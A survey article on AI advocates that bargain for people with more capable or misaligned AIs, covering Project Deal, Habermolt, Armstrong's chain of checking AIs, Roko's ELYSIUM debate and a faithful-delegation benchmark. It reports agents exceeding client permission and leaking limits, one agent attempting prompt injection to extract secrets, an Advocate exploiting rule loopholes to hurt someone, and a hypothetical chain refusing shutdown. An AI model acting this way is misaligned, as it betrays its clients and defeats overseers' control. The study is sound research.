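# AI advocates that represent humans to a more capable AI: designs and feasibility

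## What an advocate AI is and whom it argues with

An advocate AI argues or negotiates on behalf of one or more people with another AI, whose aims differ from theirs and which is usually more capable than the advocate. Researchers and essayists have proposed such systems for two purposes: getting ordinary people a fair deal from companies and governments that use AI, and pleading for humanity with a future AI that does not share human aims. Early systems of the first kind are already in use, but nobody has built one of the second kind.

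In *Project Deal* (2026), employees of the AI company Anthropic traded belongings through AI agents. One small sale shows the roles of the people and their agents. Celine had a ten-year-old folding bicycle to sell, and Celine's agent asked for about $75. Rowan's agent, which Rowan had told to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, pointed to the tires and the latch and offered $55. Celine's agent proposed $65, and Rowan's agent accepted. Neither Celine nor Rowan took part in the haggling. In a parallel run, a weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

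The *client* is the person or group an advocate represents (economists and lawyers say "principal"). Here the client is Celine, her agent is the *advocate*, and Rowan's agent, the AI on the other side, is the *rival*. These labels depend on whose side is being described, so for Rowan the rival is Celine's agent. The *capability gap* is the difference in skill between advocate and rival.

If the agents had failed to agree, Celine would have kept the bicycle and Rowan the money. What each side has without a deal is called the *disagreement point*. Suppose, with invented figures, that Celine would have sold for anything above $30 and Rowan would have paid up to $80. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and their combined gain, called the *surplus*, is $50. At $65, Celine gets $35 of it and Rowan $15. At $38, Celine gets $8 and Rowan $42. On these figures, the weaker advocate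 still left its client better off than no sale would have, and the surplus was as large as before, but most of it went to the other side.

### Misaligned rivals and institutional rivals

Rowan's agent worked for Rowan, but much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that would work for nobody. An AI is *aligned* if it pursues what the people it should serve want, and *misaligned* if it does not. The chapter *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* describes the extreme case of a misaligned rival, an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with the full range of human abilities) with ingrained goals that it pursues autonomously for arbitrary lengths of time. The chapter credits Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky with much of the discussion of such systems, and Stuart Russell with the argument that extrapolating the present aims and methods of machine learning leads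 to them. The client facing such a rival may be humanity as a whole.

An institutional rival serves a human party stronger than the client, such as a platform, an employer or a government. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect the large internet companies to deploy agents that follow the company's business logic, and they want users to have their own agents as a counterweight. The company's advantage comes from money, better models and what it knows about the client. In their account, the company's agent often mediates between the user and everyone else, so a user could easily mistake it for a personal assistant.

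Clubic's *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* describes a low-stakes example in which AJ Stuyvenberg, an American engineer, had ChatGPT renegotiate his internet plan with Verizon. After a little over an hour with customer service, the price fell from $94.99 to $69.99 a month, and he also received a $47.50 loyalty credit. A human or an AI may represent the company in such a conversation, and French operators are now deploying their own AI agents.

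The two settings can overlap. An agent that a company deploys may turn out to be misaligned with the company too, and then the client faces a misaligned rival that acts in the company's name. Other cases are milder than either, like the bicycle sale, where the rival represents a colleague.

Nearly all the experimental evidence comes from these milder cases and from commercial negotiation, so some findings may not hold against a misaligned rival. Findings about whether an advocate has understood its client should hold fairly well, because they depend little on the opponent. Failures should carry over too. If an advocate gives away its client's money or secrets to a somewhat stronger model when little is at stake, there is no reason to expect it to do better against a far stronger one with more to gain.

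Friendly settlements in Anthropic's market, however, are weak evidence about negotiating with a system that has very different aims. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and both sides ran on Claude models that the company had trained. Bargaining theory carries over only partly. Its definitions fit any two parties with preferences, but the values used in them would differ greatly between the settings.

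Some conclusions probably do not carry over at all:

- **Enforcement.** Behind an institutional rival stand people with assets, reputations and legal duties. A client whom a telephone company cheats can complain or sue (against a government this is harder). A misaligned AI more capable than the institutions around it might have no such exposure.
- **Exit.** Stuyvenberg held an offer from Comcast, a competitor, for a faster connection at $50 a month, so his disagreement point was comfortable. Kapoor and colleagues even suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal capability. Nobody can choose their counterpart in this way if a misaligned AI already controls what they need, or can take it without a deal.
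- **Known aims.** Anyone can work out that a telephone company wants to keep paying customers. An advocate facing a misaligned AI might first have to discover what it wants, and the rival could have reasons to hide this.

The inference is easier in the opposite direction. A method that protected people against a misaligned and more capable AI would presumably also work against a customer-service agent, though no one has yet tested such a method.

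### Mediators, advisers and judges

Kapoor and colleagues divide intermediaries into representatives, who act for one party, as a lawyer should, and go-betweens, who move back and forth between the parties, as a matchmaker does. An advocate AI is a representative in this sense.

A *mediator* is a neutral go-between who looks for something both sides can accept. The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that drafts consensus statements from a group's opinions. In a large British study, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, contrast it with their own platform, on which each user's agent interviews the user and then deliberates in the user's absence. In a mediated discussion, people speak for themselves and still have to read, write and come back. Having an agent represent them saves that time but makes them much more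 dependent on the agent's loyalty. Mediation may also be a poor substitute for advocacy when one side is far stronger, because a settlement that both sides accept can still be very bad for the side that would do worse without one, and a neutral party has no mandate to get that side better terms.

An *adviser* speaks only to the client. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, describes how Meta's agent Muse found a cheaper plan from the columnist's existing internet provider. Muse then asked whether it should phone the provider and ask for the retention team. Making that call would have turned it from an adviser into an advocate. This change affects safety because the client can ignore bad advice and a rival has few ways to reach an adviser directly, whereas an advocate has to take in whatever the rival sends it.

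A *judge*'s decision binds both sides, whereas an advocate can bind at most its own client, and only as far as its mandate allows. Anthropic's agents closed sales without asking the owners, which the company explicitly did not recommend for real use. On Habermolt, users can edit or withdraw what an agent has contributed in their name, but only afterwards. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, Anthropic is now considering how often an agent should consult its client during a negotiation.

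The comparison with lawyers is therefore limited. A barrister in court tries to persuade a judge who has power over both parties, and the other side's opinion hardly matters. An advocate facing a misaligned and more capable AI may have no such judge, and would then have to persuade that AI directly.

### Loyalty, influence and resistance

An advocate can help its client only if it is loyal to the client, has some means of influencing the rival, and can withstand what the rival does to it. A capability gap makes each of these conditions harder to meet.

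A loyal advocate knows what the client wants and acts on it, even when the rival or the advocate's own maker would profit from something else. Kapoor and colleagues consider the problem of ensuring this loyalty far from solved. An agent that serves someone else can be worse than having no agent, because it knows so much about the client. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that AI agents are ideal for surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to work out what each customer will pay.

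To keep up with a more capable AI, the client needs a strong advocate, probably one that is much better at negotiating than the client is. The client will then have trouble telling a shrewd concession from a betrayal. Stuart Armstrong's scheme, summarized in LessWrong's *AGI Chaining*, tries to address this with a chain of AIs in which each one checks that the next, more advanced one is trustworthy.

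It is also unclear how far an advocate's loyalty should go. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other party's interests. In a market where everyone has an advocate, each person must also deal with other people's advocates.

Influence can come from argument, trade, or promises and threats. The arguments most likely to work on a rival with different values are *instrumental arguments*, which try to show that an action serves the listener's existing goals. Promises and threats work only when they are *credible commitments*, meaning the other side has good reason to believe that whoever makes them will carry them out. In the Verizon case, much of the influence probably came from the Comcast offer, and the agent only needed to mention it and be patient.

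A wide capability gap weakens all of these. A far more capable rival may already have considered every argument the advocate can think of, and rejected the bad ones for good reasons. It may be able to do for itself most of what the client could offer, which leaves little surplus to share. If it breaks a promise, the client may be unable to punish the breach or even notice it. Influence may still be possible in some cases, because a rival can be superior in most respects and still lack something that people have.

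The advocate needs resistance because the rival may deceive, persuade, or recruit it. *Collusion* is cooperation between the advocate and the rival against the client. Cruder attacks have already occurred among ordinary commercial agents. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. NDTV Profit reports that in one of them, an agent tried to get confidential information from its counterpart by *prompt injection*, which means planting text that the other system will treat as an instruction. One attempt is not enough to tell how often agents use this tactic or how often it succeeds.

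The gap matters here because people can only guard against attacks they can imagine. Thomas Cederborg made a similar point in the discussion of Roko's *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (2024), a plan that would give every human an Advocate. He imagined a man named Steve who has only human-made rules to protect him from another person's Advocate that aims to hurt him. Cederborg argued that closing every loophole humans can find would not save Steve, because a smarter AI can find one they cannot. Roko answered that this is a problem only if the Advocates are vastly more powerful than the AIs that police them. Cederborg replied that he had assumed perfect enforcement from the start, and that the problem was the rules themselves. His reply seems right about rules written only by humans, but AIs as capable as the Advocates could also help write the rules, as Roko went on to suggest.

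Improving an advocate on one condition can make it worse on another. A more capable advocate is more likely to influence the rival and see through its tricks, but it is also harder for its client to check.

### What exists in 2026

Agents that trade and deliberate for people exist, mostly on a small scale. Anthropic's market had 69 participants. According to Clubic, Instinct, a consumer agent that cancels forgotten subscriptions, was still in an invitation-only test, and Meta offered its consumer agent, Muse, only in North America. Low and colleagues reported in May that Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents. In April Anthropic wrote that legal and policy frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". By October the company was considering digitally signed documents that would let an agent prove what its client had told it to do, according to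 NDTV Profit.

An AI advocate that represents humans to a misaligned and superior AI is so far only a proposal. Related ideas are scattered, and include Armstrong's chain and Roko's Advocates. *AI Agents to Advocate for Human Interests*, a short entry, proposes AI delegates that would represent people faithfully while keeping pace with the competition that is pushing humans aside. Claims about how an advocate would fare with a misaligned and superior AI rest on the reasoning in proposals like these, on bargaining theory, or on extrapolation from experiments in which both agents were working for people.

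## The designs that have been proposed

Four proposals describe an advocate in enough detail to compare them, but they address quite different problems. Stuart Armstrong wanted humans to be able to guide an AI far beyond their understanding. Roko wanted people who disagree about the good life to each have their own version of it. Ryan Greenblatt wanted to keep ordinary people from losing power once their labor is worth little. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to reduce the control internet platforms have over their users. All four proposals are supported by argument rather than experiment. Armstrong's is the only one in which people face an AI more capable than anything on their own side.

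### A chain of AIs that check one another

In *Chaining God*, a mailing-list message about a longer paper, Armstrong (2008) argues that humans could guide a self-improving AI that is beyond anything they can imagine. They would do this through a series of gradually less intelligent AIs reaching from that system down to themselves. He grants that the idea of limited humans guiding such a system seems ridiculous.

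In an older version of LessWrong's entry on the scheme, humans begin with an AI only slightly smarter than they are, which they can still understand and talk to. That AI builds and checks a smarter successor, then stays at its own level so that it can keep talking to the humans. The successor does the same with the next AI, until the chain of AIs reaches a system that no human could understand directly.

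The AIs in the middle of Armstrong's chain do part of an advocate's work for humanity, or at least for the people at the bottom. They question an AI that their clients cannot understand and judge whether to believe it, but they do not negotiate with it. The AI at the top is not quite a rival, because Armstrong hopes the checks will keep it on humanity's side.

Armstrong thinks people are very bad at predicting what some decisions will lead to, but good at judging whether a result is acceptable. So the top AI works out the likely consequences of different moral systems, and people still accept or reject them. This only works if the top AI describes the consequences honestly and completely. An accurate description could still omit something people would have objected to, and only the AIs lower in the chain could notice.

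LessWrong's current summary describes what to do if the chain fails. If any link, or another party, reports that the link is untrustworthy, the chain gathers diagnostic information and people start again from scratch. They also start again if the chain passes its integrity checks but behaves badly. If it keeps failing, or if checking becomes too slow for further progress, people may settle for a less advanced AI or accept one they cannot trust. If the chain refuses to shut down and can prevent people from forcing it, they can only try to negotiate. The summary says "we're probably doomed" if the chain breaks without anyone noticing.

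Armstrong admits that the design has major drawbacks. The chain learns only from present human values, so he thinks it is unlikely to produce anywhere near the best possible future. Each AI can improve on its creator only as far as the creator can understand the result. Supervision at every level slows development, and every restart takes the builders back to a system that humans can understand. According to the older LessWrong entry, the top of the chain may also have to wait for consent from the bottom before it acts. These delays would matter most in a race, because a developer who skipped the checks would probably build a superhuman AI first.

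In a seminar abstract for the Oxford Martin School, Armstrong wrote that the approach reduces the hard problem of friendliness to the "somewhat easier problem of trust". Whether trust is easier depends on how errors accumulate along the chain. If each step goes right with probability *p*, given that everything below it is sound, then a whole chain of *n* steps is sound with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* at 0.99, that is about 90% for ten steps. With *p* at 0.95, it is about 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. These values of *p* are invented, since nobody has measured it for such a chain. *p* could fall higher up the chain, where the AIs have more ways to mislead a checker, or rise, because the checkers are also better.

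Smaller steps should make each check easier, but the chain then needs more links. Suppose *n* links divide the capability gap *G* into equal steps, and the chance of a bad step is *c*(*G*/*n*)*ᵏ*, where *c* and *k* are constants. The total risk, as long as it is small, is roughly *n* times that, or *cGᵏn*¹⁻*ᵏ*. If *k* is 2, doubling the number of links halves the risk. If *k* is 1, extra links make no difference, and if *k* is below 1, they increase the risk. Adding links therefore helps only if the chance of error shrinks faster than the step size. Any chance of error that remains however small the step is must also be low, because it adds to the total risk with every link.

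The restart rule can still leave builders with an unsound chain, because it removes only the chains whose faults the checks detect. If one chain in ten is sound and always passes, and each unsound chain has a 5% chance of passing, builders who restart until a chain passes will end up with a sound one only about 69% of the time. Diagnostic information would help if the builders used it to remove the cause of a fault, but it could hurt if they merely trained the next chain until the symptom went away.

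Before starting the chain, people need a first link they can trust and a working way to shut the chain down. Building a trustworthy first link is an unsolved alignment problem, although for a much less capable AI than the one at the top. Armstrong calls the procedure "political and imperfect", since the outcome depends on what people decide along the way and how they decide it.

### An Advocate for every person

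ELYSIUM ("Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind") is Roko's proposal to give every person a utopia of their own and an Advocate that acts on their extrapolated volition. A person's extrapolated volition is roughly what they would want if they knew more and had longer to think. People can also pool their resources and live together. Each Advocate represents one person and competes with other people's Advocates, which may seek the same resources or object to what happens in that person's utopia. Baseline rules for everyone include bans on unwanted torture and on using a utopia as a weapon.

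Before the first Advocate can start, someone must have solved alignment, defined extrapolated volition precisely enough for an AI to act on it, and set up a system that enforces the rules. The commenter james oofou wondered whether there would then be any bargaining, since an aligned superintelligence could give everyone an equal share of computing power. That might settle how resources are divided, but people would still make claims about how others should live.

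Thomas Cederborg addresses those claims with a case involving Steve and Bob's Advocate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that enforcement is perfect and that every Advocate represents its client perfectly. Bob does not want to hurt anyone, but he wants an ethical AI to have built his utopia, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's loyal Advocate looks for a way to punish him.

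The rules forbid the Advocate to torture any mind it creates and require every such mind to consent enthusiastically to being created. So the Advocate designs OldSteve, the man Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve thinks he has a moral duty to exist, so he gladly consents. He then suffers horribly from conflicts within his own mind, although nobody torments him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and is horrified, but the Advocate has broken no rule and can make many slightly different copies.

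Roko's main reply was to propose AIs that enforce the rules and are as strong as the Advocates. They would not help here, because the rules permit the treatment of OldSteve. The enforcers would need a definition of harm that covers OldSteve but still leaves people free in their own utopias. Roko expected separate utopias to need little policing, since most human conflicts arise between people who live close together, but admitted to having no fully satisfactory answer.

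Roko also suggested a "cosmic block", which would keep Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg answered that this would mean deleting Steve from the memory of everyone who had known him, along with every conversation about him. Even then, Bob's Advocate would be searching for heretics and would have plenty of traces to follow. Roko granted that Bob's Advocate might instead create an "OldEve", modeled on someone very like Steve. That concession seems to seriously weaken the case for the block, because Bob's Advocate could want to punish people like Steve without knowing that he exists.

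Roko also proposed a simulated war, in which anyone could stop a computation in another utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses. The system would then destroy both sides' resources. Since both sides would lose, both should prefer to negotiate. Cederborg pointed out that this deters only people who want what they would have to give up. A majority with modest needs that holds 55% of all resources could give up 45% to destroy the minority's 45%, and live on the remaining 10%. Roko wanted a ban on threats, but this majority would not need to threaten anyone, because it would be content to carry out the attack.

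A similar problem can arise from the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the negotiators fail to agree. Cederborg cites PCEV, an earlier scheme for combining everyone's wishes, in which that outcome is a random dictator, meaning that one person picked by lot gets their way. If someone would use that power to hurt others, the others have reason to concede more to that person to avoid a failed negotiation. A loyal advocate would exploit this advantage for its client.

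His own remedy is to give each person influence over any preference about them that a powerful AI adopts, so that Steve has a say before Bob's Advocate adopts a preference for punishing him. Roko expected fights over a single AI's preferences to be worse than fights over separate places. The remedy also has trouble with OldEve, because a general preference for punishing heretics may not count as a preference about Steve. The exchange consists of thought experiments, but it makes a good case that even a perfectly loyal advocate is unsafe without limits on what its client can have it do to other people.

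### A representative for people who could lose their power

Ryan Greenblatt's essay *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (May 2025) addresses the worry that people will lose their influence, and perhaps their lives, once nobody needs their work. Greenblatt doubts that this would disempower all humans, but he thinks it could leave power with a much smaller group. One of his three preferred remedies is to give every person an AI representative that is aligned with them and competitive with the AIs that others use. He spent about an hour and a half on the essay and presents its proposals as quick guesses.

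Much of the representative's work is advising clients on how to advance their interests and on dangers they might overlook. It would warn shareholders that they were losing control of their company, or voters that elections would soon stop deciding who governs. It would also tell clients when they seem to be making a mistake by their own standards, or might want something else after more thought. Clients could turn these comments off. An ELYSIUM Advocate acts on what its client would want after reflection, whereas Greenblatt's representative suggests what that might be and lets the client decide.

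The representative may also act for its client under the client's direction. Greenblatt's example is investing the client's wealth as competitively as other actors invest theirs. He calls this "strategy stealing", which means copying whatever methods let others gain wealth or influence, so that the client does not fall behind. The rivals would mostly be companies and officials, along with the AIs that work for them. People could also have their representatives study how a whole society might stay under human control, and coordinate funding for that research among many clients.

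For this to work, the representatives must be trustworthy and widely available before most people lose their power. Greenblatt is unsure whether they could be ready in time. He therefore wants companies to release models more often, which would narrow the capability gap between people's representatives and the AIs companies use internally.

Greenblatt also wants AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models in depth, if necessary by handing the models to secure third parties. Many firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its user. He accepts that some restrictions must remain to keep people from using the models to build bioweapons. One commenter thought this retraining would be of little use for representatives, because companies already train models to be helpful and users can supply personal details in the conversation. A co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*,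 an earlier work on the same worry, expected that fitting a model to one person would take real retraining. The two are partly discussing different things, since a model can know a user's circumstances without being loyal to that user.

Greenblatt thinks aligned representatives would mostly solve the problem, though other writers disagree. His design assumes that people can have aligned AIs, and concerns who will get to use them. He does not propose representatives as protection against misalignment, which he considers fairly likely to disempower all humans.

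### Agents that users control

Kapoor and colleagues consider a nearer and more ordinary rival, the "platform agent". Platforms are companies such as Amazon or Google that stand between people and what they want online, and their agents would favor the company's products and advertisers. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to be the default, because the platforms already have the users, the data and billions invested in AI. Their alternative is an "agent advocate", which belongs to the user and has no competing duty to a platform. It would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see what it does and what data it collects.

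Some of the advocate's work is closer to evading a platform than negotiating with it. The advocate could visit a social network for its user and bring back the posts without the tracking or targeted advertising. It could merge several feeds into one, or set up a group chat among people who use different messaging services. These services make a platform easier to leave, which improves the user's disagreement point, the outcome they get if negotiation fails.

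The advocate may also handle transactions for its user. Few people pay for single articles, partly because deciding whether one is worth a few cents takes more effort than the article is worth. The advocate could decide whether to buy an article and at what price. It could even read the article first and provably forget it if the user does not buy it, so that the publisher loses nothing. Advocates could also do some of the work of organizing users to act together, which people now rarely do because it takes too much effort.

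Kapoor and colleagues list many preconditions for advocates. Advocates need capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a company that supplies a closed model may change its strategy. Open models from the platforms themselves are unreliable, since their licenses are likely to forbid uses that draw revenue away from the platform. Kapoor and colleagues also want democracies to develop public models. Users need affordable computing power, because the strongest models will not run on a personal device for some time. Regulators would have to stop platforms from blocking advocates and ensure that users can take their data with them when they switch.

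The agents also need rules for dealing with one another. Each would carry credentials that describe its capabilities and link it to a person or company responsible for its actions. Common protocols would let agents from different makers communicate. Their transactions would pass through clearinghouses, independent servers that monitor for fraud, collusion and manipulation and give victims some recourse. Kapoor and colleagues do not expect the clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do only one job. That may not be enough to prevent it, since card networks also do a fairly narrow job and have considerable market power.

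The authors raise several objections to their plan. Agents may stay too unreliable or too expensive for wide use, and people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent. A company that starts with a loyal agent could later turn it into a platform agent, and many earlier attempts to decentralize digital technology failed. The authors answer that agents can work across the platforms' boundaries, and that a single company with a good enough model can build one without waiting for the rest of the industry.

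The agents people have used so far only partly meet this standard. The agents in Anthropic's market and the assistant that called Verizon represented their users but ran on models owned by AI companies. Kapoor and colleagues count OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, among the firms that want to become platforms. Competition law and clearinghouses would also do little to restrain a misaligned, more capable AI.

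### A single spokesman for humanity

Nobody seems to have published a detailed design for one AI that would speak for humanity to a misaligned and more capable AI. The short entry *AI Agents to Advocate for Human Interests* describes several delegates rather than one, and a wider problem of competition. A few people have written appeals directly to future AIs, without an advocate.

Armstrong's scheme comes close to using AI advocates at one point, where the chain refuses to shut down and people can only try to negotiate. LessWrong's summary leaves open who would speak for them and what they could offer. The AIs lower in the chain are obvious candidates, because they built the systems above them and some may still be loyal. But the top AI would probably understand them very well too, and at least one of them has already vouched for a successor that turned out to be untrustworthy.

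*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) uses economic theory to argue that catastrophe is not certain even if a superintelligence is misaligned and vastly stronger than humanity. The analysis starts with humans who can impose credible sanctions on the AI, then weakens their position step by step, ending with a powerful AI that has no long-term stake in humanity's future. If the argument is right, humans might sometimes have something to negotiate about with such an AI. However, the paper analyzes the AI's incentives and does not propose a design for a negotiator.

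Nobody has worked out a design, perhaps partly because some of the people most worried about such an AI consider negotiation hopeless. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning. Four of the pessimists argue that a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so humans could neither control it nor negotiate with it. An advocate more capable than any human would weaken this argument somewhat, but most of it would still apply if the rival were far more capable than the advocate.

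A single spokesman would also have to take instructions from people who want incompatible things. Greenblatt and Kapoor's group largely avoid this problem by giving each person a separate advocate. But a single powerful rival could exploit that separation by offering a few clients an excellent deal in exchange for abandoning the rest.

### The designs compared

| Design | Client | Rival | What the advocate may do | What must already work | How developed |
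|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's chain | Humanity, through the people at the bottom | The AI at the top | Question and check the next AI, report distrust | A trustworthy first link, reliable checks at every step, a way to shut the chain down | A paper and short summaries |
| Roko's ELYSIUM | Each person | Other people's Advocates | Shape the client's utopia, negotiate with other Advocates | Alignment, a definition of extrapolated volition, rules that a smarter AI cannot get around | An online proposal and a debate about it |
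| Greenblatt's representatives | Each person | Companies, officials and their AIs | Advise and warn, invest and act under the client's direction | Aligned, competitive AIs for everyone before most people lose power | Part of a short essay |
| Agent advocates (Kapoor and colleagues) | Each user | Platforms and their agents | Block tracking, move between services, buy and sell, coordinate users | Open models, affordable computing power, competition rules, credentials, clearinghouses | A detailed position paper; existing products match it in part |
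| A single spokesman | Humanity | A misaligned and superior AI | Unspecified | Unspecified | No worked-out design |

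## How an advocate learns what people want and stays loyal to them

Every design in the table assumes that the advocate knows what its client wants and keeps acting on it. The advocate asks the client questions, writes down what it understood, acts on those notes in the negotiation, reports back, and revises the notes if the client corrects it. Errors can enter at each step and carry into later ones. Habermolt, the platform where people's agents deliberate for them, probably offers the fullest record so far of how this works with real users.

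### From an interview to a mandate

A Habermolt agent begins by interviewing its user, much as Anthropic's agents did before trading started. It keeps what it learns in a free-text *memory*, which it uses in every deliberation it joins. The user sets how often the agent looks for new deliberations. The agent joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough, and writes an opinion in the user's name without consulting them. If the user sends it to a particular deliberation, the agent first interviews them about that topic.

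The agent's questions can change a person's answers. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys) describes a parent whose agent asks about banning social media for children under 15. The parent leans toward a ban when asked how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The paper gives this as an illustration and reports no measurement, but pollsters have long known that the wording of a question affects the answer. The parent probably has both concerns, so an agent that asks only one of the questions will record part of their view as the whole.

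The agent can introduce more distortion when it turns its memory into an opinion. Low and colleagues compared the opinions within each deliberation using cosine similarity, which is higher for texts that are more alike. The average similarity was 0.745 when agents wrote opinions from memory alone and 0.649 when they first interviewed their users on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is", although almost all the agents had a substantial memory of their user. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar.

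A plausible explanation is that the model fills gaps in what it knows about the user with its own usual answer on the topic. The evidence is suggestive at best, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through such an interview may already hold more unusual views. Similar opinions could also be accurate if the users really agree, but it is very unlikely that 36 people would have chosen the same four opening words.

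Users rarely correct their agents. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, only 8 had ever revised one, even though a weekly email shows each user the recent action that another model rated most likely to misrepresent them. Low and Duys think people don't bother to check when the outcome of a deliberation changes nothing for them. Clients with money or rights at stake may be more careful, though they would also have more complicated decisions to check.

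When a user does correct the agent, the correction usually enters its memory and affects what it writes later. It does not change the opinions the agent has already given in similar deliberations, so the user has to find and fix each one, which is more work the more active the agent has been. The platform also cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake or the user changed their mind. Late corrections can still help in a deliberation that stays open, but in a negotiation the advocate may already have closed the deal.

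### How much to leave to the advocate

A client could prevent such mistakes by approving every move, but this may worsen the results. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of dividing the work in a bargaining game with 243 participants. Groups of three traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or declined it.

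Each participant played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An *Advisor* suggested a move that the player could change. A *Coach* commented on a move the player had drafted. A *Delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, powered all three, and players could decline its help on any turn.

Zhu and colleagues measured each group's surplus as a share of the most it could have gained. Groups without AI had reached 0.537 in an earlier experiment. Access to the Delegate raised the share by 0.084, while the Advisor and the Coach made no clear difference (0.006 and 0.026). The average gain per person with the Delegate was 0.028, a third of the group's gain. Dividing 0.028 by the fraction of players who used the Delegate to make proposals gives 0.043.

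None of these gains is firmly established. The group result had a *p*-value of 0.033, which rose to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help, and the individual results were weaker. The comparison also depends on groups from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

Participants preferred to keep control. When asked which they would use again, 44% chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate, 15% the Coach and 21% none of them. Zhu and colleagues attribute the Advisor's poor results to a "human filter". Players who asked the Advisor for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Only about 30% of Coach users changed their offer after hearing its comments. The model also took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left these players less time to think.

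The filter does not fully explain the results, however. Players accepted almost as many AI-assisted trades in Advisor games as in Delegate games (158 against 160), and these trades were nearly as valuable. The larger difference was in the trades people proposed without AI, which produced more joint surplus in Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's offers improved everyone's trading. They also note that good bargainers may have chosen to trade without AI when the alternative was a Delegate.

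In Delegate games, players who never used the AI for a proposal earned slightly more on average than those who did (0.218 versus 0.201). This is encouraging for the group, but a client who hires an advocate wants a personal benefit as well as a larger total for everyone.

The game also leaves out the difficulty that Habermolt's users faced, because each player's wishes were a list of chip values and the AI knew exactly what its client wanted. Outside the game, a client who edits a proposal may be correcting something the advocate had misunderstood. Zhu and colleagues point out that people may also prefer smaller, more even trades because these help maintain trust. The case for full delegation is therefore strongest where clients can easily state everything they want.

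Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise, a "veto window" in which the advocate announces a move and carries it out unless the client objects in time. If clients are as inattentive as Habermolt's users, most would miss the window, which would amount to full delegation. It may be better to require the client's explicit consent for a few decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Keeping to the mandate during a negotiation

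An advocate with a clear mandate may still depart from it once it starts talking to the rival. According to *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), developers have mostly trained and tested agents for conversations with a single human, the user the agent is meant to help. An advocate has to be loyal to someone outside the conversation while talking to a party that may want the opposite of what that person wants.

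Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested how well models manage this. The benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 252 situations, such as refund claims, hospital bills and disputes with landlords. Models play each situation against seven different rival tactics. The rival's concessions follow a fixed script, so every model faces the same opponent. A simulated client answers the model's questions and can grant or refuse permission.

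The client sets two thresholds. The agent may accept an offer at once if it meets the upper threshold, must reject it if it falls below the lower one (the worst terms the client would take), and must ask the client about anything in between. The agent also needs the client's consent before sharing some documents. In 30% of the situations, the client tightens the lower threshold partway through. In 10% of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away.

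Liu takes five duties from American agency law, which governs people who act for others, and turns them into checks on the record of each negotiation:

- **Loyalty:** never agree to terms worse than the client's current limit.
- **Obedience:** stay within the authority the client has given, and ask before going beyond it.
- **Confidentiality:** keep the client's limit, weaknesses and sensitive facts from the rival.
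- **Candor:** report the rival's offers to the client accurately.
- **Diligence:** use the available remedies, such as an appeal to a higher level, when an institution refuses to move.

An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. Liu scores candor and diligence separately.

Across 17 open-weight models, faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple rule-based program reached 92%, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the benchmark generates its scenarios. Of the agreements the models made, 48% breached at least one duty, which a count of completed deals would not have shown. Some of the agreements with a breach still left the client better off than their limit required.

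Most models were better at respecting the client's limit than at keeping it secret. In one negotiation, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but said its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, and the provider settled at $145. Depending on the model, agents disclosed the limit in 2–80% of negotiations, agreed to something worse than the limit in 1–26%, and acted without the necessary permission in 2–23%. After a client had tightened the limit, 13% of agreements met only the old one.

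Because the rival's behavior is fixed, Liu could calculate how much a disclosure worsens the client's deal. On a scale where 0 is a deal at the client's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could get, the rule-based program averaged 0.70. With one added sentence that revealed the limit, it averaged 0.00. The same sentence lowered two language models' scores by about 0.3 in comparable cases, a smaller drop because their deals were worse to begin with.

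These are worst-case prices, because once the scripted rival learns the limit, it offers exactly that amount and does not change its offer. Liu notes that current models often fail to exploit such information. A far more capable rival probably would exploit it, so the assumption may be more realistic for the rivals an advocate is meant to face than for today's.

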